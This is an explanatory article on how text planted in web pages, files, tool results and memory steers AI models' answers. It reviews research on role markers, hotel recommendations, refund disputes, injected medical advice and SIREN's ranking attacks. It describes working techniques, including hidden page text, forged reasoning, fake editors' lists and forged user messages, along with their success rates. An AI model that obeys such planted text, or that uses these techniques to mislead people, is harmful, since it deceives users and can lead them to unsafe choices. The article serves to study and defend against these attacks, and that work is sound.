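# Misleading a Language Model's Users Through Text Planted in Its Context

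## How outside text becomes part of a model's answer

A language model writes by computing which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next, appending it to the text so far, and repeating the calculation. Chatbots, AI search engines and office assistants all run on such models, and many of these products no longer rely on the model's training alone. Before the model begins its answer, the software around it collects web pages, files and messages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. Strangers wrote much of that material, so a person who edits a wiki, posts a review or sends an email may be writing part of a model's input, and may be doing so to change what the model tells someone else. Text placed for this purpose is called planted text, and any harm it does comes from a reader believing the answer.

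Suppose a user asks an assistant for the best hotel in a city. The assistant's search returns ten pages. Seven favour Hotel A and three favour Hotel B, and someone promoting Hotel B can edit one or two of the ten. A traveller who read all ten would probably lean towards Hotel A. Whether the promoter can shift the assistant's answer towards Hotel B depends on how the pages reach the model and how the model processes them.

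### The context as a single sequence

The context is all the text a model receives before it answers. For the hotel question, it would typically start with system instructions, in which the developer sets the assistant's task and tone. The user's question and any earlier turns of the conversation come next, followed by the passages that the search found. The context also includes the text of any file the user attached, such as a conference programme with a page of recommended hotels, and tool results, which are the output of other software the assistant calls, such as a service that looks up room prices. Many assistants also have a stored memory of notes from earlier conversations, such as a note that this user travels with a dog, which the system adds to the context of later ones. The user would know who wrote perhaps two of these parts.

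A developer's program gives a chat model a list of messages, each with a role, such as "system" or "user", and a content. A template then converts the whole list into a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model processes text, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software library many developers use to run open models. Short marker strings in the sequence show where each message begins and which role it belongs to. These markers differ even between Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which grew out of the same base model, and using the wrong set makes the output much worse. The model has learned turn-taking as a pattern in text to continue, so if a developer leaves out the final marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, some models carry on writing the user's message instead of replying to it.

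### What role markers do and do not enforce

The application assigns the roles, and it may assign them loosely. OpenAI (2024) defined the "user" role in its message format as the place for what end users write and also as a "catch-all" for other data meant for the model, so a stranger's document could arrive under the same label as the user's question. Later formats separate the two. For its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI lists a distinct role for tool output and places it last in the order of precedence, after system, developer, user and assistant. That order takes effect because OpenAI trains its models to follow the "chain of command" set out in its *Model Spec* (2025). No separate software stops text in one role from influencing the model as text in another would.

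In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then a leading OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the sentence to be translated contained an instruction to write something else. The software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, by analogy with SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. The fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as part of the command. Willison wanted the same separation for language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. He soon noted that one GPT-3 model already took its instruction and its input in separate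 fields and was still vulnerable, and in April 2023 he added that the separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture language models then used.

On this reading, prompt injection has the same fault as SQL injection, in that data can be treated as commands, but it can't be fixed in the same way. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison has become dangerous because it leads experienced web engineers to expect the same type of fix. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. In his example, a candidate hides a line asking for approval in a CV that a recruiter's system will score. The recruiter regards that line as data, but nothing in the model's machinery makes the model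 treat it that way. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), a post from Austria's computer emergency response team, traces the same confusion back to the American telephone network, which carried its control tones on the same line as callers' voices, so anyone with a suitable whistle could imitate a 2600 Hz signal. The post's author had not yet seen an equivalent of SQL's parameterised query for prompts.

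In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role markers affect the role a model assigns to text internally. They built probes, small classifiers that estimate this role from the model's internal activations at a given token. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in each of five role markers, so that only the marker could account for a difference. They then wrapped the user messages from 200 real conversations in the marker for tool output. Wording affected the estimated role more than the marker did: across four open models, the probes put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88 per cent on average, and that of "tool" never above 20.

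Models do not obey everything a web page contains. When Ye and colleagues hid plain orders in a page that an agent had to summarise, all but one of the models they tested followed them in at most 2 per cent of runs. But in a further 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the hidden order registered least as user text to 70 per cent where it registered most. This suggests that the models' resistance is a trained habit, which can be strong, rather than a firm boundary. The probes covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the exact figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

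The hotel question has a further difficulty that better markers would not remove. Developers give retrieved text a low rank so that the model won't follow instructions in it, but they still want the model to use the information it contains. A sentence praising Hotel B can therefore influence the answer as its author hoped, even if it is correctly labeled and the model treats it as outside material.

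### From question to cited answer

The assistant in the example uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design in which a system searches for passages, adds them to the context and has the model answer from them. Companies rarely publish the details of their systems, but *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) lists the main components of Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 search assistant of 2023: one that generates queries from the conversation, a search engine, one that generates the answer and one that adds the citations. Any such system must also choose which search results to use and copy them into the context before the model answers.

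The user's question is seldom the best search string, so the system, often using the model itself, rewrites it as one or more queries and may add details from earlier turns or from memory. A search engine then returns a list of results ranked mainly by signs of relevance and popularity. People have long optimised their pages for these signs to rank higher, and Greshake and colleagues point out that an attacker can use the same techniques to get a planted page in front of the model.

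The system then selects from the list, because the list is usually far longer than it can use. In the example, it keeps ten pages, and perhaps only the paragraphs of each that best match the query. An edit by Hotel B's promoter matters only if it is in a selected passage. The software then inserts the selected passages into the context, commonly with a title and an address for each. It copies the text it extracts from the page, which can differ from what a visitor sees. Greshake and colleagues placed text in a web page where no visitor would notice it, and the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser still read it. Once inserted, the promoter's sentences are in the same sequence of text as the developer's instructions and the user's question.

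Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. No step in this process counts the pages for and against. The model may well pick up the seven-to-three split, but nothing in the procedure requires the answer to reflect it. No written rule determines how much weight a vivid passage about Hotel B, or one that closely matches the user's wishes, gets relative to the seven others.

Citations help users less than they seem to. A link shows which page the system credits for a statement, but not who could edit that page, and the page may not support the statement. In one of their Bing Chat tests, Greshake and colleagues planted an instruction not to give answers drawn from the *New York Times*. The assistant then claimed that the newspaper had lost its credibility, citing as evidence an article about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge. It also ran new searches during the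 conversation to find support for the planted instruction. A system that can search again while it answers can repeat the whole chain several times, using queries that the planted text has already shaped.

Stored memory can let planted text affect conversations after the one in which the model first read it. Greshake and colleagues built a GPT-4 chat application with a simple store for notes. In one session, planted text led the model to save part of that text to the store. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then the planted text took effect again. The effect was harmless (the assistant talked like a pirate), and the user had to ask the application to read its memory. In a product that reads its memory without being asked, a note saved from a promoter's page saying that the user likes Hotel B's chain would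 be treated in next year's search as the user's own preference.

### Harm without code execution

The promoter's sentences change the numbers from which the model computes its next token. The search, the template and the model all run as code, but the computer does not run the planted text as a program. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and the comparison fits assistants equipped with tools to some extent. If an assistant only answers questions, the planted text can affect only the wording of the answer. The technical part of the attack ends when that answer appears on the screen, and the reader must then believe that Hotel B is the best in the city and book it. In data theft or an unauthorised action, by contrast, the system itself sends out the private file or makes the payment, whether or not anyone believes its answer.

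Greshake and colleagues gave the name indirect prompt injection to attacks through content that a model reads on a user's behalf, rather than through the user's own message. The same paper listed "manipulated content" as a separate danger alongside data theft, intrusion and malware. This category covers wrong summaries, biased answers, suppressed sources, disinformation and undisclosed advertisements. The researchers showed examples of each on Bing Chat, including a denial that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. They inserted the text into local copies of pages to avoid exposing other people to it. The examples show that such attacks are possible, but the paper reported no success rates.

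More recently, *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of planted text in a setting close to the hotel case. A provider could write only the text attached to its own product, one of three candidates. It had no access to the user's private information and gained no permissions, and the published facts about the products stayed the same. GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six models, including GPT-5, took turns playing the user, who made the final choice. Compared with neutral text, the provider's planted instructions raised the share of users who chose its product in all 18 combinations of user model and test environment. The average increases in the three environments were 77, 47 and 34 percentage points. In a third of the test cases, the provider's product was weaker on quality and cost, though it always met the user's basic requirements. Every user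 was simulated, so the figures describe how models respond to a model's recommendation, and people may be easier or harder to persuade.

The common advice to developers who want to prevent this is to include only trusted context in a prompt. In course notes from Loyola Marymount University, this means validating the sources of documents, sanitising retrieved content, and limiting context and memory.

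## When an answer has been manipulated

Following that advice requires judging which text would do harm, and that depends on what counts as a manipulated answer. An assistant might recommend Hotel B because of a promoter's edit or because of three honest reviews, and its answer could be the same word for word in both cases.

### Influence as a difference between two runs

The influence of a piece of text on an answer is the difference it makes to the probability of that answer:

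influence = P(answer, with the text in the context) − P(answer, without it)

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same context can produce different answers, and an experimenter has to run the system many times to estimate how likely each answer is. If the assistant in the hotel example recommended Hotel B in 20 of 100 runs without the promoter's edit and in 65 of 100 with it, the edit's influence would be 45 percentage points. At least 45 of the 65 recommendations would have depended on the edit, but the experimenter could not tell which ones from these figures or from any single answer.

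The result also depends on what "without" means. If the experimenter deletes the whole page, the assistant might recommend Hotel B in only 12 runs, because the page also held honest praise that added 8 points. Restoring the page's earlier wording isolates the effect of the promoter's change. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*. They captured the pages a live search had found, altered one offline, and gave the model the same pages in the same order. They ran this test only on Anthropic's models, because OpenAI's and Google's search tools did not allow both the capture and the exact replay.

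*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) takes logarithms before subtracting. With natural logarithms, the invented rise from 20 to 65 per cent scores 1.18, while a rise of only 9 points, from 1 to 10 per cent, scores 2.30. This suits rare and serious events such as an unauthorised payment. For a recommendation that thousands of travellers will read, the plain difference better reflects how many people are affected.

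Deleting one passage at a time can mismeasure the effect of planted text. If a promoter puts the same praise on two pages, removing either may change nothing because the other remains. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an attacker who spreads complementary parts of a message over several inputs. Removing any one part might then cancel the whole effect, so adding up the effects measured for each part would overstate the total. It is safer to compare the original answer with one produced after removing all the planted text at once.

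When a system searches repeatedly, a page can also change the answer by changing the next query. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) had a small model answer 1,000 questions by searching Wikipedia. They then deleted each document it had read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first passage gave only her name, Linda Lingle, but the model needed the name for the search that found her party. About 36 per cent of the documents were like this one. They did not help a model that saw them alone with the question, but the search went worse without them. A comparison that holds all the other pages fixed would miss this kind of influence.

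### Influence without manipulation

The passage about Lingle was ordinary encyclopedia text, and it determined the answer. Any source worth retrieving can change an answer, since there would otherwise be no reason to search for it.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) measured such ordinary influence by asking twelve models to choose among five invented hotels whose details varied at random. A top guest rating raised the probability of a recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, a high price lowered it by 30.0, and an eco-label raised it by 11.6. Nobody had planted anything, and most travellers would want an assistant to consider ratings and prices. Being listed first was worth about $12 a night, although the order carried no information about the hotels. The models also responded to list position and the number of reviews without mentioning either in their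 reasons, so asking an assistant why it chose a hotel is a poor substitute for comparing runs. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, so current figures may differ.

A passage's large influence on an answer doesn't prove manipulation either. Kim and colleagues treat an outside passage as suspicious when it influences an action, such as sending a message, more than the user's request does. That makes sense for actions, which should depend mainly on the user's request, but a hotel recommendation should depend heavily on the retrieved pages.

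### Authority over the decision

A definition of manipulation therefore needs a second condition. The most developed proposal is source authority, which is a source's entitlement to settle a particular question. The user, the system or the situation sets this entitlement. For example, a hotel's booking system can settle whether a room is free on Friday, but not whether the room is worth the money.

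In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to commands. One author reviewed all 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two test suites for AI agents, and found for each a routine situation in which a legitimate user might request the same action. For example, moving a software project to another account is routine maintenance if the project's owner requested it but sabotage if a stranger's comment prompted it, even though the two commands may be worded identically and differ only in origin.

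Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, a paper from Amazon, extend the boundary from commands to claims. On their definition, outside content is an indirect prompt injection when it attempts to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. It need not contain an instruction or divert the system from its task. They count a case as an injection if it meets three conditions:

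1. The attacker controls content that the system reads while doing a legitimate task, and writes it using only invention and what someone in the attacker's position could know.
2. The user's request fixes the decision, or names a record or procedure, visible to the system, that resolves it, and the attacker is aiming for a different result.
3. Accepting the content would produce a harmful outcome that the researchers specified beforehand.

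In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer, who may submit evidence, writes in that evidence that the refund is $1,074.99. This claim is an injection because buyers can describe the damage but have no authority over the amount. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave for wanting a refund, the buyer would be the proper source, and a false story about the damage would not meet the second condition. Zhang and colleagues call such a false claim misinformation and note that detecting it ordinarily takes independent evidence.

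A single document can contain both legitimate evidence and manipulation. In another of their cases, the seller of a used camera submits test results in a dispute over $2,799.99, and the agent should read them. But the same submission includes planted text that presents the buyer's measurements as mere opinion, when the platform's policy determines whether they are.

An attacker can cause the same wrong refund by creating any of several false beliefs. Zhang and colleagues distinguish six kinds, adapted from a mathematical model of decisions made with incomplete information, and use them to compare defences. The hotel examples are invented.

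| Belief under attack | Question it answers | Refund case | Hotel counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | What outcome should the system pursue? | It should pay $1,074.99 | It should recommend Hotel B |
| Decision rule | What rule governs the choice? | Policy adds the $175 repair cost to refunds for damaged items | Only hotels renovated this year qualify |
| Consequences | What will happen after an action? | A smaller refund will make the buyer's bank reverse the payment | Guests at Hotel A will lose their deposits |
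| Available actions | Which choices are open? | The system cannot process a smaller amount | Hotel A has no rooms left |
| Meaning of an observation | What does a figure mean? | The $899.99 on display leaves out a repair allowance | Hotel A's rating predates its new owner |
| State of the world | What is true now? | The authorised total is $1,074.99 | Hotel B has the city's highest rating |

Only the first belief closely matches the familiar case of an instruction hidden in a web page. The text that plants the others can look like ordinary evidence. In 38 of the paper's 90 cases, the harm lies in text that the agent writes, such as an email or a note on a dispute, rather than in a wrong payment. A person may then read that text and believe it.

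### The forms of a misleading answer

A manipulated answer can mislead without containing anything false. *RCMN* (2026), a study of public discourse, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence and context warrant. Suppose Hotel B is cheap and has a pool, but builders will be working next door until spring. In the simplest case, the assistant falsely writes that the building work is over.

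A selective answer uses true statements to give the wrong impression. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave models the same six facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable. They compared each model's neutral summary with one it wrote for an institution with a goal, such as attracting customers. The models seldom left facts out, but they moved the favourable ones forward and softened the others, for instance by writing "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900. With GPT-5.4, the balance of facts included did not change, while the measure of favourable wording rose by about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The goal came from the system instructions, not from planted text, so the study shows which distortions models readily produce but not how often planted text can induce them.

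An omission leaves the builders out of the answer. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) distinguishes withholding, where a speaker gives part of the requested information but leaves out a material fact they know, from evasion, where the speaker does not give the requested information. If a traveller asks whether Hotel B is quiet and gets a paragraph about its pool, the model has evaded the question. Planted text can also cause an omission by discrediting a source, as it did in Greshake and colleagues' test with the *New York Times*.

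An attack can change a ranking while leaving every description accurate, for example by moving Hotel B from third place to first. A model can also repeat flattering claims about a business without moving it up the list, so Caville and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the chosen business reached first place.

An otherwise correct answer can contain a false contact detail. For example, the assistant describes Hotel B accurately but gives someone else's telephone number, and the traveller reads out a card number to a stranger. The authority test works well here because the hotel is clearly the authority on its own number.

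A manipulated answer may state a claim with more certainty than the evidence supports. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception by language models, lists this false confidence separately from false claims about the world. Stored memory can produce it. In an experiment in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), the memory tool mem0 turned one unverified remark that someone had become an administrator into a dated record with no sign of doubt, and agents then granted that person access. A hotel recommendation can go wrong in the same way if one anonymous post saying that Hotel B is "supposed to be quiet" becomes a flat statement that it is quiet. Caville and colleagues point out that a claim from a single page with a stake in the answer may appear as part of the model's own judgement, so the reader has little reason to suspect its source.

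### Promotion, satire and honest mistakes

A hotel that calls itself the best in the city on its own website is trying to influence the traveller's choice. Zhang and colleagues' one-sentence definition, if read literally, would therefore make every advertisement an attack. Their second condition prevents this, because a traveller who asks for a good hotel has not named a record that the hotel's claim contradicts. Hotels also have authority over much of what they publish, such as when breakfast ends.

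Such pages can have considerable influence by legitimate means. *The End of Rented Discovery* (2026) scored hotels' websites from 0 to 15 on how thoroughly they covered what travellers search for. AI search cited every hotel that scored 6 or more and none that scored less. The Kadoya Hotel, an independent with no technical search optimisation, scored 13 because its site had answers to 33 common questions, a guide to 13 sights and a regular blog. This is promotion, because the hotel speaks openly for itself and gives an assistant useful information to pass on.

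The hotel goes further if it uses the page to give the assistant instructions. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with product providers, a recommendation produced this way could be relevant to the user and accurate about the product. They still class the provider's text as an attack, reasoning that permission to publish content does not include authority to direct the user's assistant.

A paid "top ten" list is harder to classify. If the publisher states that hotels paid for their positions, the list is advertising, and an assistant that repeats the ranking without the notice is itself misleading the user. If the publisher hides the payment, readers and models may take the list for an independent judgement. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe many attacks as supplying a false fact about the context, such as who sent a message, that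 would make the desired action appropriate if it were true. A hidden payment fits this description because it makes a hotel's promotion look like a reviewer's opinion. On that view, the list is manipulative even if every hotel on it exists and is described correctly.

Satire can make an assistant's answer false without any attacker. If a humour site awards Hotel B a prize for the thinnest pillows in Europe and an assistant reports the prize as real, the fault lies in how the system read the article, because the writer did not publish the joke to change what a model tells people. A rival who copied the joke onto a review site for assistants to find would be planting text.

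A guest who misremembers and writes that Hotel B has a lift has misinformed the assistant without manipulating it. Zhang and colleagues' use of "misinformation" is less intuitive, because it depends on the source's authority and not on its honesty. If the hotel's own page gives the wrong breakfast hours, that is misinformation whether the hotel forgot to update them or lied. A hotel that lies so that assistants will repeat the lie has manipulated the answer in the everyday sense, but it has not committed an injection as Zhang and colleagues use the term. Both kinds of falsehood mislead the traveller, but they need different remedies. Checking a source's authority would expose the buyer's refund claim but would not catch a hotel lying about itself.

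### Authority that nobody stated or can check

The authority test works only if someone can tell who has authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of someone who emails a request for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the approval is real, the agent should act on it, so an agent that ignores every such claim will refuse legitimate refunds. But if the agent believes every such claim, anyone can get a refund by claiming to have approval.

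They develop this into a proof. If two situations look identical to the agent after every check it can make, it must pay with the same probability, p, in both, even if payment is right in one and wrong in the other. It therefore pays a fraction p of the fraudulent claims and refuses a fraction 1 − p of the genuine ones. If p is 0.1, it refuses nine in ten fraudulent claims and nine in ten genuine ones. Better judgement would not help, because the agent has no further evidence to judge.

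The proof does not establish that such pairs always exist. A system can tell the two situations apart by asking the user or verifying a cryptographic signature. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each check covers only some of the claims an attacker could invent. In their experiments, two of Meta's filters for prompt injection hardly distinguished emails that claimed prior authorisation from near-identical emails that did not, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. When a model attacking an email assistant could revise its emails over repeated attempts, it got the assistant to send unauthorised messages in 96.7 per cent of scenarios, most often by forging an earlier message from the user.

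People often delegate in casual language, so there is often no explicit statement of authority to forge. In the same study, three models carried out 30 to 36 per cent of requests that fell outside what the user had delegated. When they could see a history of earlier, legitimate requests, they carried out 7 to 25 per cent. The models could thus infer some unstated boundaries, but none did so reliably.

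Zhang and colleagues accept that authority may be impossible to verify at the moment of decision, so in every test case the user's request names the source that resolves the decision. They write that cases without such a statement fall outside their test set, but not necessarily outside prompt injection. This keeps their measurements sound but leaves untested the common situation in which nobody has named a source. Two annotators who independently reviewed 111 draft cases agreed least often on authority, at 84.7 per cent, compared with 92.8 and 98.2 per cent for the other two conditions.

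An operator can fill part of the gap with a general policy. *The Devil is in the Context* takes a source's trust status from the system's own rules, which might, for example, classify email from colleagues as trusted and email from outside as untrusted. But such a label covers everything a source sends, while the source's authority depends on the question. A colleague's email can settle when she is free to meet but not what the refund policy is.

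### "Which hotel is best?"

The authority test helps least with questions like the traveller's, because no record lists the best hotel in a city and the answer depends on what the traveller values. In Baig and colleagues' audit, price mattered most when the models were choosing for a family on a budget, and the eco-label mattered most for an environmentally minded couple. A page that promotes Hotel B cannot meet Zhang and colleagues' second condition, because there is no agreed source for it to contradict. The condition can apply to a narrower question. If the user asks which hotel near the station has the highest guest rating on a particular booking site, the site's own figures are the authority, and another page that gives a different figure meets the condition.

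For the open question, comparing the runs still shows how far the planted text moved the answer, but not whether the change was wrong. Deciding that requires judging what answer the pages justify, given who wrote them. People will reasonably disagree about two similar hotels, but they will disagree less if seven independent pages favour Hotel A and the assistant chooses Hotel B because of a sentence that Hotel B's owner wrote.

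Even here, the decision about what the assistant should do clearly belongs to the user. An instruction on Hotel B's page to rank the hotel first takes that decision away from the user, so it counts as an attack under the authority test. A mere claim that Hotel B is the finest in the city is not clearly an attack under that test, however much it changes the answer.

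## Commands and claims in planted text

The instruction and the boast on Hotel B's page also affect the answer in different ways. The instruction to rank the hotel first is a directive, meaning a planted instruction to do or say something. "Hotel B is the finest in the city" is a claim, meaning a planted statement presented as fact or judgement, with no instruction. A directive works only if the model mistakes data for an instruction, whereas a claim can work even when the model is answering from its sources as intended. Training a model to ignore planted directives may therefore do little to protect against claims.

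### Why directives sometimes work

Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may ignore a command on a web page. It may recognize the page as outside material, in which case the wording of the command shouldn't matter. Or it may have learned in training to refuse similar commands, which gives little protection against unfamiliar ones. Ye and colleagues argue that current models depend mostly on the second. They cite earlier studies in which human attackers succeeded almost every time against models with near-perfect scores on standard tests.

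Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to act on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues put a forged version of this reasoning on a web page, beside a hidden order for an agent to upload a private file. Agents seldom obeyed the order alone, but when the forged reasoning was included, they uploaded the file in 56 to 70 per cent of runs.

In another set of tests, the imitation accompanied a harmful request in the user's message. An absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as often as a plausible one (60 against 63 per cent). But when the researchers kept the argument and reworded the imitation so that it no longer sounded like the model's own reasoning, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. Style mattered far more than logic, which fits the view that models infer who is speaking from how the text sounds. All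 six models came from OpenAI, and neither set of tests concerned biased answers. An order to praise Hotel B would face the same obstacle as an order to upload a file, though it might look less suspicious.

### Injected medical advice

A directive inside the user's own message doesn't face that obstacle, because models are meant to follow users. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*), Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm such a directive can do. They wrote 12 clinical scenarios and ran six-turn conversations between simulated patients and each of three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

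In half the conversations, a program added hidden text to the patient's message at the third turn, when the patient asked for treatment. In some scenarios, this text used details of the patient's case to promote red ginseng or the opioid oxycodone. For most of the more dangerous recommendations, it cited invented guidelines or invented reviews of medical trials. Each scenario ran three times per model with the hidden text and three times without it, for a total of 108 conversations of each kind.

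At the fourth turn, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with hidden text (94.4 per cent) and in 4 of the 108 without it (3.7 per cent). The hidden text therefore raised the rate by about 91 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave the unsafe advice in every conversation with hidden text. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36, and refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with nausea.

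The patient then asked whether the treatment was safe. At the sixth turn, the unsafe recommendation persisted in 75 of the 108 conversations. The opioid scenarios inflate this figure somewhat. In those scenarios, the advice persisted in 18 of the 36 conversations with hidden text, but 10 of the 36 without it also contained mildly inappropriate opioid advice at that point.

In October 2025 Lee and colleagues repeated the thalidomide scenario on larger models, this time simulating malicious code in the patient's browser that altered the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. No model recommended it in the 15 control runs. One scenario and five runs per model are too few to rank the models, but they show that larger models can be misled too.

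These results do not show how often a web page could produce the same advice. The model would have to mistake the page's directive for the user's words, whereas in this study the directive was already in the user's message. The study also can't separate the effect of the directive from that of the invented guidelines, which are claims. Its breakdown by severity is unreliable too, because it counts 36 conversations for the most dangerous scenarios, but the paper lists five such scenarios, which would make 45.

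### SIREN: claims and directives on the same page

Caville and colleagues compared the two kinds of text more directly. They used SIREN, their method of replaying captured pages with one page altered, to test Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on four questions. The questions asked for ranked lists of restaurants, wildlife tours, hotels and vegan pizza, each in a named city. Each pairing of model and question was one test setting, for eight settings in total, with 9 to 28 pages each.

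In each setting, the researchers chose a real business to promote. Seven of the eight were missing from the model's original list, and the eighth ranked third of three. The edited page was on the business's own site in two settings and on an independent blog or guide in the other six. A second copy of Sonnet 5 acted as the attacker and wrote the edits. The target model then answered from the altered set of pages, and a third model call reported the business's rank to the attacker. The attacker had up to 20 attempts, each starting from the unedited page, and the trial ended once the business reached first place.

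Every trial used one of 23 techniques, which differed in where the text went, whether it was a claim or a directive, and whether the attacker encoded it. Caville and colleagues ran all 23 in four settings, then took eight that had done well and ran them in the other four settings, for a total of 124 trials (92 plus 32).

The business reached first place in 62 of the 124 trials. It never did in 160 control runs with the unedited pages, so chance variation is an unlikely explanation. The success rate was 43.5 per cent with the full set of techniques and 68.8 per cent with the selected eight. The overall rate of 50 per cent therefore overstates how well an average technique worked.

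To measure smaller movements as well, the researchers used the normalised rank gain:

normalised rank gain = (starting rank − best rank) ÷ (list length − 1), limited to between −1 and 1

A business missing from a list of five counts as rank 6. If it reaches first place, the gain is (6 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 1.25, which the limit reduces to 1. If it reaches second place, the gain is (6 − 2) ÷ (5 − 1), which is also 1. A high average gain therefore means businesses moved near the top, but not always to first place.

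The table gives the mean gain for claims and directives placed in the same part of the page. Attributes are link titles and the text descriptions of images, which visitors seldom see.

| Placement | Form | Both models | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Claim | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| Visible text | Directive | 0.208 | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| Attributes | Claim | 0.562 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
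| Attributes | Directive | 0.146 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| Attributes, encoded | Claim | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Attributes, encoded | Directive | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.000 |

Visible claims put the business first in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 for visible directives. The claims took the ordinary form of an invented question and answer, a statement about what experts recommend, or a made-up editors' list. The made-up list was the most reliable, succeeding in all four settings.

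Part of the gap may come from the particular directives used. They imitated system messages, and Sonnet 5 sometimes described them as embedded instructions and named the page they came from. One of the three visible techniques also told the model not to recommend a rival, which would not necessarily help the target business. Without that technique, however, the directives' mean gain rises only to about 0.28, based on the ranks that Caville and colleagues list. The planted instructions in Wang and colleagues' product experiment had much larger effects on what GPT-5 recommended. SIREN therefore shows that plain claims can work better than easily recognised directives, but not that directives are always weak.

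One trial shows how the attacker improved its claims. Sonnet 5 had left a tour operator out of its top three, and the attacker added claims to the attributes of the operator's own site. General praise got the operator only an honourable mention. On the seventh attempt, the attacker switched to specific review figures, like those Sonnet had cited for rival operators, and the operator rose to second. Sonnet still attributed the figures to the operator, writing that the operator "markets itself as" top-rated. When the attacker repeated the same badge across many links, the operator dropped off the list. A more selective version on the ninth attempt put the operator first, and Sonnet stated the invented figures as fact.

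Success usually took several attempts. Of the 124 trials, 12 succeeded on the first attempt, 40 within five and 62 within 20. In the four settings with all 23 techniques, none of the 46 trials against Sonnet succeeded on the first attempt, and 12 succeeded within 20. The experiment doesn't show whether the attacker learned from the feedback or benefited only from having more tries. A promoter who could obtain the pages and query the model could test text the same way before changing the live site.

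Caville and colleagues then replayed each of the 62 successful edits in ten fresh sessions. The business came first in 80.5 per cent of these replays, with 93.6 per cent for Haiku and 58.3 per cent for Sonnet. Edits developed against Haiku transferred poorly to Sonnet, putting the business first in 17.5 and 22 per cent of replays on the two questions where the researchers could test this.

The surrounding pages stayed the same in all these replays, so the 80.5 per cent does not measure how long an edit would last on the changing web. The study also did not test whether a live search would retrieve the edited page. Its 124 trials come from only eight settings and one provider, and trials in the same setting share a question, a business and a set of pages. The attacker could also invent facts, so a promoter restricted to true statements might do worse.

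### When a claim contradicts what the model knows

A planted claim may contradict what a model learned in training. Earlier studies of such conflicts seem to disagree, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two of them. In 2021 Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced correct names in passages with wrong ones, and models kept to their trained answers about 47 per cent of the time. In 2024 Jian Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and the models followed them about 96 per cent of the time.

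Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to coherence. If someone changes only the name in a passage, the other details still fit the original person, and the model can detect the mismatch. A passage written around the false answer has no such mismatch. This explanation comes from comparing the two studies, not from a direct test, and improvements in the models may account for some of the difference. Still, the fluent passages are closer to planted text, because a promoter writes a page to be convincing.

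In a new experiment, Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 per cent. Without the sentence, these models had answered only 46 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer for it to replace. But that can't explain the whole result. On the third of the questions whose subjects were most widely read about on Wikipedia, Claude and GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer 98.7 per cent of the time.

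The models resisted more when they had already answered. If Claude or GPT-5.5 gave an answer in one turn and saw the false sentence in the next, it changed its answer about 85 per cent of the time overall and about 71 per cent on the best-known subjects. A search assistant normally reads its sources before it answers, so it rarely has an earlier answer to keep.

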